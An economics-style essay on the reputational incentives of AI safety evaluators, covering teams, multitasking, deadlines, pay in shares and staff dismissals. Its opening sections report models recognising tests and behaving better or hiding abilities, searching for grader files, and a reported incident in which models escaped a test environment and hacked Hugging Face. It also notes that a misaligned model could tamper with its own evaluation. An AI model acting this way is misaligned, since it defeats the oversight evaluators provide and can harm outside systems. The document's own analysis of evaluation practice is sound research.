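Some models can tell when they are being tested, and they may behave better as a result. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reported that the rate of this awareness had risen from 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in some experimental models. Some models searched for the files that would grade them. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 scored 60% on a measure of evaluation awareness from Neo Research, a safety lab in Singapore. These percentages come from different tests, so they don't show how fast awareness is growing, but they do show that the problem affects models from more than one developer.

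Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, warns that a model that can deceive and recognise tests could appear harmless during an evaluation and behave differently once deployed. A careful evaluator could then report finding nothing and later look careless.

In the example of 100 models, suppose that 8 of the 20 dangerous ones recognise both the thorough and the thin test and hide their ability. The thorough evaluator now finds about 11 problems instead of 18 and misses 9 instead of 2. Her careless colleague finds about 4 instead of 6 and misses 16 instead of 14. The colleague used to miss seven times as many problems as she did but now misses fewer than twice as many, so missed problems are a much poorer guide to who was careful.

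When models can recognise tests, a good evaluator can also make her tests more realistic, or suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested and see how its behaviour changes. Hobbhahn reports that removing this awareness increases covert harmful behaviour, so an evaluator who takes these steps should find problems that others miss. Models that recognise tests could therefore make her care and skill more visible if her audience judges her by what she finds, but they mostly add noise if it waits for failures before judging her.

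### What the Hugging Face incident reveals about evaluators

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity test escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's chief executive called the incident "possibly the first of its kind", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Although it happened during testing rather than after release, an audience might try to judge the people who test models from a public failure like this.

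Some of the evidence looks bad for OpenAI's staff. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity in June, and that on-call staff decided not to stop the evaluation. OpenAI later accepted that, with the benefit of hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. To judge the decision fairly, an outsider would need to know what the staff saw at the time and how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless.

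Other evidence suggests causes beyond the evaluators' work. OpenAI's monitoring did not alert the researchers running the test, and the company learned of the breach only a week later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Axios adds that OpenAI's training may have inadvertently reinforced some of the behaviour involved. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the incident mainly as a security issue, and later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. A security engineer, a training researcher, a manager and an evaluator could each have prevented some part of the incident.

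Anthropic and Meta said in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. This makes it less likely that one unusually careless team was to blame, though several developers could have been careless in the same way.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that nobody could have caught the problem by testing the finished model, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, with access like an employee's, so it stood to benefit from this conclusion. Its point about timing still seems right, and it means the incident reveals almost nothing about how well anyone tests finished models.

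Careful testing may even have made the incident more likely. According to Forlini, OpenAI found that its models behaved worst when they had a task that might be impossible and plenty of time and reasoning tokens to spend on it. A careful evaluator gives a model those resources to find out what it can do. Someone who had run a smaller version of the same test, with less time and fewer tokens, might have learned less and had no incident to explain. A careful evaluator also makes sure that the model can't escape, so this doesn't excuse what happened. But an evaluator who was careful about one part of her work could have ended up with a worse public record than someone who was careless about all of it.

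If an able team had a 2% chance of such an incident and a weak one a 3% chance, an audience that initially thought the two types equally likely would still think, after an incident, that there was a 40% chance the team was able. Managers who can read the internal messages should learn more than this, but outsiders have less evidence. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger thezvi (2026) complained that OpenAI's technical report showed little self-reflection about decision making and safety culture, which an outsider would need to understand before judging anyone's care.

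### Reporting only "below the threshold"

Developers often reduce months of testing to a verdict that a model is above or below some threshold of danger, which hides most of what the evaluator did. Dewatripont and colleagues give an example in which hiding detail strengthens incentives, although one might expect it to weaken them.

A student's grade is her talent plus her effort. Her talent is 0, 1 or 5 with equal probability, and she doesn't know which. Her effort is 0 or 1, and the disutility of working is between 1/3 and 2/3. If employers see her exact grade, working improves their opinion only if her talent is 0, because they then think it is 1. Her expected gain is 1/3, so she doesn't work.

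Now suppose the school reports only whether a student got at least 1. If employers expect students not to work, they take a pass to mean a talent of 1 or 5 and value it at 3. Working guarantees her a pass and raises her expected reward from 2 to 3, so she works. Once employers expect everyone to work, a pass is worth only 2, because everyone passes. Students still keep working, because one who stopped would fail one time in three and lose 2/3 on average, which outweighs the effort she would save.

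Pass/fail reporting works here because it puts a mediocre student who passes in the same category as a brilliant one, which makes even barely passing well worth the effort. Dewatripont and colleagues also show that exact grades always give a stronger incentive than pass/fail if grades depend on luck as well as talent, and both have distributions with a single peak and tails that fall away quickly, as the normal distribution does.

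The sign example gives an idea of how much stronger. Suppose the audience sees only whether the evaluator's record z is above some line, with R at 1 and everything else as before:

| What the audience sees | Care when s = +1 | Care when s = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| The exact record | 1.45 | 0.55 |
| Whether it is in the top half | 1.29 | 0.71 |
| Whether it is in the top 5% | 1.10 | 0.90 |

Coarse reporting moves the evaluator back towards the level of care she would take without reputational stakes. This is a loss if care improves her record and a gain if care worsens it. The effect is strongest when nearly every evaluation gets the same label, such as "below the threshold".

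A danger threshold also differs from an exam because its label describes the model rather than the person doing the work. A student works to join the large group that passes. An evaluator can join the large group whose models are "below the threshold" with little work, and extra care can only remove her from that group by revealing a danger that a thin test would have missed. The verdict would motivate her as the exam motivates the student only if her audience highly valued the rare finding that a model is above the threshold.

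The audience's expectations also matter. If outsiders assume that most tests are thin, they will learn little about an evaluator from a reassuring verdict, and a careful evaluator will get no credit for giving one. *Robust Contracting with Career Concerns* (2025) examines this problem for workers who also receive bonuses, and finds that a bonus large enough to produce effort when the market expects effort may fail when the market expects shirking. Rodina (2020), in *Information Design and Career Concerns*, finds that the value of more precise information depends on whether effort makes a worker's results reveal more or less about her ability.

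A developer that wanted to motivate its evaluators could rate their evaluations instead of relying on verdicts about models. *Optimal Rating Design under Moral Hazard* (Saeedi and Shourideh, 2020) works out which ratings produce the most effort. If effort shifts results steadily upwards, the rater should publish everything. If effort mainly makes results more consistent, as maintenance does, the rater should give all the good results the same label and publish the bad ones in detail, because extremely good results then owe more to luck than to effort. If effort makes both very good and very bad results more likely, as research often does, the rater should publish the good results in detail and group the bad ones together.

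Reading transcripts and checking graders look more like maintenance, since they mostly prevent bad mistakes and expose implausibly high scores, while inventing new ways to attack a model looks more like research. For the routine checks, a developer would do best to give every sound evaluation the same plain label and expose the poor ones. A system card that reports only a verdict on the model does almost the opposite, because it gives a careless test that missed a danger the same reassuring label as a thorough test that correctly found none.

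## How far one evaluator's effort determines the result: teams, several tasks and limited time

So far we have assumed that the evaluator works alone on one test, for as long as she likes. Holmström's model likewise assumes that a worker chooses her effort freely, and that each unit of effort adds a full unit to a result she alone produces. Neither assumption is safe for a real evaluator. A biology evaluation may need one person to write the tasks, another to build the harness and a third to check the grader, and all of them have a release date to meet.

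### Ten people, one result

Suppose n evaluators produce a single result, which is the sum of their abilities and efforts plus noise:

y = (θ₁ + … + θₙ) + (a₁ + … + aₙ) + ε

The audience knows who is in the team but sees only y. When it judges one member, her colleagues' abilities get in the way just as luck does, because any of them could be the reason for a good result. If abilities are independent and equally uncertain, the variance of the result is nσθ² + σε², and only σθ² of that comes from her. She therefore adds effort until:

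marginal cost of effort = Rδσθ² / (nσθ² + σε²)

With one member, this is the single-worker formula. With R at 1, δ at 0.9 and both variances at 1, effort falls quickly as the team grows:

| Team size | Effort per member | Total effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.82 |

Ten evaluators with a joint result together put in less than twice the effort of one evaluator working alone. If each had her own record, they would put in ten times as much as one. Measuring the joint result better would hardly increase their effort. Even if all luck were removed from it, each member would choose an effort of only 0.09, because the audience still couldn't tell whose work was good.

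A release decision involves even more people. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 says that the Bio, Cyber and Takeoff Intel teams tested the model and summarised their findings in a report. A fourth team, Alignment Stress Testing, critiqued the report, and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive made the decision. One question was whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. The model had roughly reached the benchmark scores below which Anthropic could easily rule this out. The company relied mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could do it. Extra effort by one evaluator on a benchmark task would probably have had little effect on that conclusion.

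### What named credit would change

The team formula assumes that the audience knows who the members are, but readers of a system card may not. In the Opus 4.6 card, the account of the release decision credits teams and office-holders without naming anyone who ran a test. The title pages of Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) and its card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) list no authors either. Two days after publishing the June card, Anthropic added a note on what CAIS, an outside organisation, had contributed to one of the tests for chemical and biological danger, giving it public credit that individual employees usually don't get.

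Outside readers give an evaluator no reputational incentive if the report doesn't name her. Listing all ten contributors would raise her effort to 0.08. Naming the person responsible for each test, as some audit reports name the partner in charge, would raise it to 0.45 if the noise in each test were independent and had a variance of 1. In practice, the difference between listing contributors and naming no one is smaller, because an evaluator can tell a prospective employer what she worked on. The employer then has to find out how much of the work was hers.

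Naming individuals can give team members a reason to obstruct each other, as *From Team Spirit to Jealousy* (Koch and Morgenstern, 2005) shows in a model of two-person teams. A talented worker who makes an effort may discover a better way to do her part of a project, but she can use it only if her colleague cooperates. If employers see only whether the project succeeds, neither worker gains by obstructing the other, though each is tempted to rely on the other's effort. If employers also see how good each contribution was, but not whose it was, both workers have a stronger reason to make an effort. If employers know who made each contribution, a worker with no new idea may prefer to block her colleague's.

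Suppose half of evaluators are talented, and a talented one who tries finds a better method 60% of the time. If one evaluator improves her half of a test and the other visibly does not, the audience puts the chance that the second is talented at 29%. Now suppose that an evaluator who finds no improvement always blocks her colleague's improvement, so the audience sees neither half improved unless both evaluators succeed. It can't tell who failed, and puts the chance that each is talented at 45%. The unsuccessful evaluator therefore gains by blocking her colleague, who has less reason to look for improvements.

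Chalioti's (2016) *Team production, endogenous learning about abilities and career concerns* similarly finds that workers may help or sabotage their colleagues to make themselves look more able. This matters more for evaluators who depend more on one another. Someone testing a model's hacking ability can do little to spoil a biologist's test, but two people who share a harness and a computing budget can easily slow each other down. Refusing to interrupt one's own work to help a colleague also doesn't look like sabotage.

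Koch and Morgenstern's middle case suggests a compromise. A system card could describe how well the team built and checked each test and list everyone involved, without assigning individual credit. This would give up some of the incentive that individual credit provides, but nobody would gain by spoiling a colleague's work.

### Colleagues who can see the work

A manager who has watched ten people prepare an evaluation can tell who found the broken grader. If the manager's opinion determines promotions, each evaluator has something close to an individual record inside the company, and her effort could be near 0.45 even if outsiders reading the system card never learn her name. This is the best reason to doubt that the team formula describes internal evaluators well.

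Colleagues also have a reason to press one another to work harder. If one member of the team of ten unexpectedly works one unit harder, the audience raises its estimate of every member by an eleventh of a unit. The present value of that gain is 0.08 for her and 0.74 for the other nine combined. If the team could enforce the level of effort that best served the group's reputation, each member's effort would be 0.82. The team would then work much harder, but its reputation would not improve, as with Holmström's lone worker.

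Yildirim (2025), in *The economics of career concerns in teamwork*, argues that organisations can strengthen incentives by making members care about the team's reputation. His suggestions include making cooperation easier, putting talented people together and limiting outside competition for individuals. Limiting outside competition may be risky for evaluators, because Stratton found that workers with few outside offers gain little from good news about their ability. An earlier version (2024) also recommends letting team members see more of one another's work.

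Junior colleagues may also motivate senior evaluators, whose effort fades once the audience is sure of their ability. *Something to prove* (2007) shows that senior people can regain an incentive to work by hiring juniors whose reputations are still uncertain. In that model, the seniors work for the sake of their firm's reputation, and the juniors hope to take over the firm. The effect is probably weaker at an AI developer, because a senior evaluator can't sell her team to a junior one.

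Pressure from colleagues helps only if careful work improves the team's visible record. In the earlier example, an evaluator whose audience judged her by punctuality cut her care from 1 to 0.55. In a team of ten with a joint punctuality record, she would cut it only to 0.92, because the audience would learn little about her in particular from a late result. But if her colleagues could make her serve the group's reputation, they would want her to finish on time, and her care would fall to 0.18. A close-knit team may therefore test much more or much less carefully than ten strangers would.

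Review by another team is less likely to go wrong in this way, because the reviewers don't share the first team's record. Anthropic's Alignment Stress Testing team presumably learns more about one evaluator's care if its members open the transcripts than if they only read the report.

### Visible tasks and unseen ones

Reputation also affects which tasks an evaluator spends her effort on. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied the same effect in bonuses, beginning with a dispute about paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the opponents could be right, and that even an employer with a good measure of one task may do best to pay a fixed wage.

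Their argument assumes that people don't mind doing some work, so a worker on a fixed wage will willingly put in some hours and divide them among her tasks as her employer asks. If all her tasks are equally tiring, even a small bonus for one will lead her to spend all her hours on it. Their Proposition 1 concerns a building contractor whose client can measure whether he finishes on time but not, for example, his attention to detail. If the job is worthless without that attention, the best contract includes no bonus for finishing on time, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

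Reputation acts like a bonus for whatever the audience can see. In an evaluation, that might be the number of tests, the charts in the system card and the date the results arrive. It is much harder to see whether the evaluator checked that a test drew out the model's full ability. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 system card reports that, on one automated test, an experimental harness more than doubled the performance achieved with the standard one. An evaluator who had stopped at the standard harness would still have had a respectable-looking result to publish.

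To see how the two kinds of work compete, let v be her effort on visible tasks and u her effort on unseen ones. She would choose 1 of each if nobody's opinion mattered, and departing from this costs her:

(v − 1)²/2 + (u − 1)²/2 + (v − 1)(u − 1)/2

The last term makes extra work on one task more burdensome when she is already doing extra work on the other. As before, δ is 0.9, both variances are 1 and only v affects her record. Suppose also that the evaluation is worth v × u, because there is little value in a well-presented test where the model never showed what it could do, or in a thorough test that nobody writes up.

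| Reputational stake | Visible effort (v) | Unseen effort (u) | Value of the evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| R = 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| R = 1 | 1.60 | 0.70 | 1.12 |
| R = 2 | 2.20 | 0.40 | 0.88 |

A moderate stake improves the evaluation, because the extra visible work more than makes up for the lost checks. Above a stake of about 1.7, the evaluation is worse than it would be with no stake. The evaluator works longer total hours with any stake than with none, so a manager who judged care by hours would miss the problem.

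Doing one task could also make the other easier, and in Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula this raises the best bonus. An evaluator who reads transcripts to find striking examples for the system card may also notice a broken tool. In that case, a stake in the visible examples would also encourage the unseen check for broken tools.

An employer can set a bonus to zero, but it can't control what rival companies think of its staff. Holmstrom and Milgrom's other remedies are easier to use. They recommend giving each task to one person, and grouping tasks so that one job contains the easily measured work and another contains the rest. A developer might have some evaluators run standard benchmarks against a deadline, and give others a secure salary to look for what those benchmarks missed. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory also favours strict limits on outside activities when an employee's main work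 is hard to measure. For an evaluator this could mean limits on publishing her own research, though outsiders might then have no way to judge her.

Corts (2007) gives a reason to keep some joint responsibility even when an employer can measure each worker separately. Holding a team jointly accountable exposes workers to more risk, but it gives the manager a richer set of measures, which can reduce the neglect of unmeasured tasks.

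The evidence for the multitask theory mostly concerns pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite studies of electronics manufacturers, which found that the best predictor of whether a firm employed its own sales staff instead of independent agents was how hard individual sales were to measure. This fits their prediction that firms prefer employees with weak incentives when performance is hard to measure. The evidence doesn't show how strongly concern for her reputation draws an evaluator away from checks that others don't see.

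### Several missions

In *The economics of career concerns, part II* (1999), Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole applied career concerns to government officials, whose agencies often have several missions. They found that having several missions weakens officials' incentives, and more so when outsiders don't know which one an agency is pursuing. In *Socially Responsible Agencies* (2023), Tirole sums up the first result as "grasp all, lose all".

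In Holmström's additive model, adding a second test can reduce an evaluator's total effort. Suppose she divides her time between a biology test and a hacking test, the same ability matters for both, each result has its own noise, and how tired she gets depends only on her total effort. The audience judges her on two results instead of one, so it gives each a weight of a third instead of a half. An extra hour can improve only one of the results, so her total effort is 0.30, compared with 0.45 with only one test.

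Tirole (1993), in *The Internal Organization of Government*, found that people may also neglect tasks their audience ignores when results reveal more about talent the more effort people put in. In his example, students can study mathematics, Latin or both, but universities select them on mathematics. The students therefore neglect Latin, so their Latin grades reveal little about their talent and the universities are right to ignore them. Evaluators could similarly concentrate on hacking tests because their audience looks at those, even if biology tests matter just as much. In one of Tirole's examples, people could also divide their effort evenly, but not if they have even a slight private preference for one of the tasks.

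Tirole calls a mission fuzzy when an official concentrates on one goal and outsiders don't know which. Outsiders then hesitate to give her full credit for a success, which may have been luck in a task she neglected, or full blame for a failure. In the examples that Tirole and Dewatripont had worked out by then, people made less effort than they would have with a single clear mission.

This problem is severe for staff who both improve models and judge them. Suppose an evaluator trains a model to refuse dangerous requests and then tests how often it refuses. The model nearly always refuses, either because she trained it well or because she tested it badly. If her audience takes the high refusal rate as a sign of ability, both good training and lenient testing improve her reputation. With the same preferences and stakes as the evaluator in the sign example, she would put 1.45 units of care into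 the training and 0.55 into the test. Tirole's example of incompatible tasks is an electricity company that must sell more power and advise its customers to use less.

Having different people improve and test the model would remove this conflict. The person improving it could build a reputation on models that behave well, and the person testing it on the faults she finds. Tirole argues that government agencies that advocate opposing causes, with a referee to decide between them, may work better than one agency that tries to balance everything. Anthropic's process for Opus 4.6 has some of this structure, since one group writes the report, another criticises it and two senior people decide.

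The 1999 paper also finds that specialisation strengthens officials' incentives and that professionalisation gives an agency a sense of mission. In Tirole's example, lawyers at the US Federal Trade Commission may emphasise the legal side of a case to impress law firms, while economists emphasise the economics to impress other economists. An evaluator trained as a biologist may likewise want a test that biologists would respect, regardless of what the rest of the company notices. But safety evaluation may not yet be a profession with its own standards. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports that there are many questions about the state of the science and the field's independence, even as Anthropic and OpenAI expand their work with outside evaluators.

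Specialists also neglect work outside their specialty. Tirole quotes the political scientist James Q. Wilson, who observed that diplomats take little interest in embassy security and that fighter pilots look down on air transport. A biology team and a hacking team might each do excellent work and still miss a model's bad behavior in an area that neither covers.

### When time runs out

An evaluator can't respond to a higher stake if she has no more time. Suppose she would choose 0.45 units of effort at a stake of 1 and 0.90 at a stake of 2, but the deadline allows only 0.30. She puts in 0.30 in both cases, and a more informative record wouldn't change that. If the developer doubles the limit to 0.60, she puts in 0.45 at the lower stake and 0.60 at the higher one, so the extra time raises her effort more when the stake is higher. Limits on computing power, or on access to a version of the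 model without safeguards, work the same way.

Higher stakes can still do harm under a deadline, because she can move time from one task to another. In the example of visible and unseen tasks, suppose she has only 2 units of effort to divide between them, so any visible work she adds replaces an equal amount of unseen work. The value of the evaluation falls from 1 without stakes to 0.80 at a stake of 1 and 0.19 at a stake of 2. The moderate stake that improved the evaluation when she had spare time now makes it worse. She might instead ask for a later deadline, and she would presumably argue harder for one the more her reputation depends on the quality of the test.

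The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had compressed its safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that the company was giving staff and outside groups days for work that had previously taken months.

Outside testers were still short of time and access in July 2026. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some had only days to test a model before its release, where they used to have weeks. Researchers often shared a single connection to the model and soon reached its usage limit. Bigger tests were also becoming too expensive. The head of one testing company said that a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark would require him to buy unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, said testing periods were short and access was limited because developers let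 outsiders in voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with them.

Internal evaluators have better access. Anthropic's staff tested Opus 4.6 at several points during its training, including versions without safeguards, so they could do some of their work before the final model was ready. Computing power doesn't seem to have been very scarce either, at least for ordinary capability tests. They ran each of the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 15 times.

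They were still short of time. The same card says that staff used Opus 4.6 itself to debug its evaluation infrastructure, analyse results and fix problems "under time pressure". Anthropic warned that, as schedules remain tight, teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand. The company thought the risk was small for this model, but a misaligned one could use such changes to interfere with its own evaluation. Two months later, the card for Claude Opus 4.7 included a comment from another Claude model, acting as reviewer, that staff had also produced that evaluation under real time pressure. These are one company's admissions about two models, and they don't show how many checks its evaluators skipped.

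AI tools may ease the limit on an evaluator's time. A model can go through 300 transcripts overnight, but the evaluator then has to decide how carefully to check its findings. It is even harder for others to see how carefully she checked them than whether she read the transcripts herself.

A developer or a government could also give evaluators more time. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a company register each version of a covered model with an auditor and, for a fixed number of days, use that version internally only for safety testing. The period would begin at 10 days and might eventually reach 90. Every evaluator would have at least that long, and finishing early would not bring the model into use sooner, so her reputation would depend less on speed. Whether she spent the extra days reading transcripts would still depend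 on who would judge her work and how much their opinion mattered to her.

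## Whose opinion matters to an evaluator, and what it is worth

Holmström's worker has one audience, and everyone in it sees the same results and wants the same thing. An evaluator has at least five, and each sees a different part of her work:

| Audience | What it usually sees | What it can give her |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | Drafts, transcripts, colleagues' opinions, missed deadlines | Pay, promotion, better assignments, dismissal |
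| Rival developers | Published results, references, interviews | A job, or an offer that gets her a raise |
| External evaluators | Any work they do with her | A job, professional respect |
| Researchers | Papers, talks, system cards | Standing in the field, collaborators |
| The public | Headline ratings, incidents | Attention, support in a dispute, blame |

If each audience judges her only on the record it sees, the incentives add up. In the sign example, where she would choose a care level of 1 if nobody's opinion mattered, her care becomes:

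a = 1 + δ(s₁R₁ρ₁ + s₂R₂ρ₂ + …)

Suppose the evaluator's managers judge her by punctuality and rival developers judge her by the problems she finds. Taking more care makes her less punctual but helps her find problems. Both stakes are 1, but the managers have a fairly clear record of her work (ρ = 0.5) and the rivals a poor one (ρ = 0.2). With δ at 0.9, she chooses a care level of 0.73. The rivals' stake would have to rise to 2.5 to cancel out the managers' influence.

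### What each audience rewards

Managers' opinions probably matter most to an evaluator, because managers see the most of her work and control her pay. It is less clear that they reward care. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter that twenty Democrats in the US House of Representatives sent to OpenAI in October 2026. According to the letter, two employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly in testing, and the executives answered that testing had to be quick to keep releases on schedule. The letter took this from The New York Times, so it is a distant account of one exchange. If it is accurate, those executives were unlikely to think better of an evaluator for slowing a test down.

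Rival developers hire people for their reputations in safety, at least for senior roles. OpenAI recruited Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026 to run its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). A junior evaluator has less to show a rival, because system cards rarely name her and she can't take her transcripts to an interview. But if she can find work elsewhere, she depends less on her managers' approval. Dewatripont and colleagues suggest that government agencies run by professionals with careers outside the agency may perform better and gain more autonomy from their political superiors.

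Researchers mostly judge one another by their papers, and developers have published few on safety testing. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) counted 80 papers on safe AI development from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. Only 9 were mainly about safety evaluations, compared with 31 about improving human feedback. The count is now old and leaves out system cards.

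An employer can also control what other researchers see. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reports a complaint that OpenAI did this, and OpenAI's reply that it had expanded its economic research. That dispute was about economics, but a safety evaluator presumably needs her employer's permission to publish too.

### Serving two masters

An act that impresses one audience may annoy another. *(Good and Bad) Reputation for a Servant of Two Masters* (Bar-Isaac and Deb, 2013) studies a worker whose two audiences want opposite things, such as a middle manager who answers to a finance director and a marketing director. She is naturally suited to one kind of work, but neither director knows which. In each period she takes two actions, and each can suit one director, suit the other or be a compromise. She gives up nothing by following her nature, something by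 compromising, and at least as much by going against her nature as by compromising.

An evaluator's two masters might be managers who want quick verdicts and outside researchers who want thorough tests. Suppose each master pays her according to the two actions it expects from her: 2 if both suit it, 1.6 if both are compromises, 1 if one suits it and the other suits its rival, and 0 if both suit its rival. Each compromise costs her 0.2, and each action against her nature costs her 0.3. If she had no reputation to build, she would follow her nature, and the two masters would pay her a total of 2.

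When both audiences see everything, she can do better by building a reputation for compromise, perhaps by testing the most dangerous abilities thoroughly and the rest quickly. The audiences then pay her 3.2, or 2.8 after her costs. If she is patient, she won't give this up to save a little effort, because both audiences would notice.

When her managers see one action and the researchers see only the other, the compromise breaks down. An evaluator who is thorough by nature could show the researchers her best work, and they would conclude that she was on their side and pay 2. Her managers would still see a compromise and pay 1.6. Both audiences can foresee this, so one possible outcome is that she shows her managers speed and the researchers thoroughness, and each pays only 1 because it knows the other is getting the opposite. After her costs she has 1.7, less than if she had no reputation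 to build.

Bar-Isaac and Deb find that this pattern holds generally in their baseline model. Concern for reputation makes the worker better off when both audiences see everything, but when they observe her separately it can make her worse off and never better off. They add that a worker who is observed separately may do best to give up one audience and credibly serve the other. An evaluator could do this by leaving for an outside testing organisation, or by staying and no longer caring what outsiders think.

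Even with a single audience, a better reputation may not be worth more. In Bar-Isaac and Deb (2014), *What is a good reputation?*, the return to reputation can rise over one range and fall over another when audiences have different preferences. A manager might value an evaluator known for finding problems until he starts to expect her to find one in every model he wants to release. Her reputational stake would then be positive while she was little known and negative once she was well known for strictness.

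### How uncertain her ability is

Holmström's result also requires an audience that is unsure how good the evaluator is. No published study seems to have measured how much safety evaluators differ in ability. The field is young and its tests keep changing, so there is probably a lot to learn about how good most evaluators are. But developers hire from strong applicants, which narrows the differences, and a manager may learn within months things about an evaluator's ability that outsiders never find out.

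Dewatripont and colleagues consider an audience that sees both a worker's ordinary result, y, and a separate signal, z. The signal, which could be a prize or an entrance exam, depends on her ability but not on her current effort. They show that publishing z weakens her incentive to work if a high z is good news about ability and the noise has a well-behaved distribution, such as the normal.

The published research record that cut the evaluator's effort from 0.45 to 0.30 was one such signal. Under their general rule, once the audience knows y, a high z raises its estimate of her ability. But for any given y, more effort means that ability and luck must have contributed less, so z is likely to be lower, which counts against her.

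They also derive a formula that holds for any distribution of ability as long as the noise is normal. The incentive is 1 − σε²I, where I is the Fisher information, a measure of how precisely a statistician could estimate her effort from her result. Reputation therefore gives her less incentive to work when her results reveal more about her effort. This happens when people already know her ability well, because less of the variation in her results then comes from ability.

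This gives a prediction about newcomers and established researchers. With R and the noise variance at 1 and δ at 0.9, the two-period model gives:

| Evaluator | Variance in beliefs about her ability | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomer from an unfamiliar background | 2 | 0.60 |
| Typical entrant | 1 | 0.45 |
| Entrant with one earlier result, as noisy as the new one | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Established evaluator with nine such results | 0.1 | 0.08 |

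The established evaluator would need a stake 5.5 times as high to match the typical entrant's effort. She may well have one, because more people follow her work and better jobs are open to her. The model doesn't cover how fame changes R.

Fame in another field matters much less. Suppose an entrant is a machine-learning researcher whose research ability everyone knows exactly, and research ability has a correlation of 0.5 with ability at testing. Her research record removes only a quarter of the uncertainty about her testing ability, and her effort is 0.39, not far below the typical entrant's. A developer that moved its experienced evaluators to unfamiliar kinds of test might likewise restore some of their incentive, because their records would reveal less about their ability at the new work, but it would lose some of their expertise.

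### Paying evaluators in shares

Delaney and colleagues expect a reputation for safety to help an AI developer attract talented staff and customers, and they note that safety work reduces the risk of a large incident that would damage the company's reputation. These benefits change an evaluator's own reputational stake only if the company passes some of them on to her, most directly by paying her partly in shares, as AI developers commonly do.

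Critics see a conflict of interest when evaluators own company shares, because reporting a danger may lower the shares' value. They would pay evaluators in cash instead. Suppose an evaluator owns $1 million in shares and finds a danger that would delay a release and cut the share price by 2%. Reporting it costs her $20,000. If she keeps quiet and the danger later causes a scandal that cuts the price by 30%, she loses $300,000.

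If she considered only her shares, she would report the danger when the chance of a scandal was above about 7%. Her shares would encourage her to report dangers that are likely to embarrass the company. But she can't lose more than $1 million in a disaster, so if the chance of one was below 2%, she would lose money by reporting even a danger that would destroy the company. Harm to other people would count only if it affected the share price before she sold.

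Defenders of shares mainly reply that a warning is more credible when it costs its author money. A manager who knows that an evaluator is giving up $20,000 has less reason to suspect her of exaggerating. They add that colleagues are more loyal to someone paid on the same terms as everyone else, and more likely to accept a decision that hurts them all.

In the earlier example of 100 models, 20 of them dangerous, an evaluator on a cash salary might warn about 18 of the dangerous ones and raise 8 false alarms, so each warning would have a 69% chance of being right. If she is paid in shares, she keeps quiet when she is less sure. She might then warn about 12 dangerous models and raise 2 false alarms, so each warning would have an 86% chance of being right. Her managers would have better reason to believe her, but they wouldn't hear about 6 dangerous models she would have reported on a cash salary.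 The shares do more good than harm only if the managers would otherwise have ignored a good many of her warnings.

Some critics object that a company should act on an evaluator's estimate of the risk, regardless of how loyal she seems or what she gave up to give the warning. That would be better, but few would claim that developers already work this way. Her sacrifice also won't persuade colleagues who think she doesn't care about money.

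Paying evaluators in cash looks better for careful testing. A warning that costs an evaluator money can be credible only after she has found something to warn about, and her conflict of interest starts before then. If she would lose $20,000 by finding a danger, she has a reason to leave the 300 transcripts unread, and nobody will notice that a warning is missing. The change would also be fairly cheap, because evaluators are a small part of a developer's staff. But the company would have to define who counted as an evaluator, and people might be less willing to move into the job.

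### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator can also lose her job. On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to audit it. Wang was a programme manager. Their work overlapped with an internal evaluator's but also involved monitoring models and dealing with outside groups.

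A week later the three published a letter. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) describes the letter and their individual statements. They denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to the press and denied any wrongdoing in their contact with METR. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company's reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and had not acted on her request to remove it.

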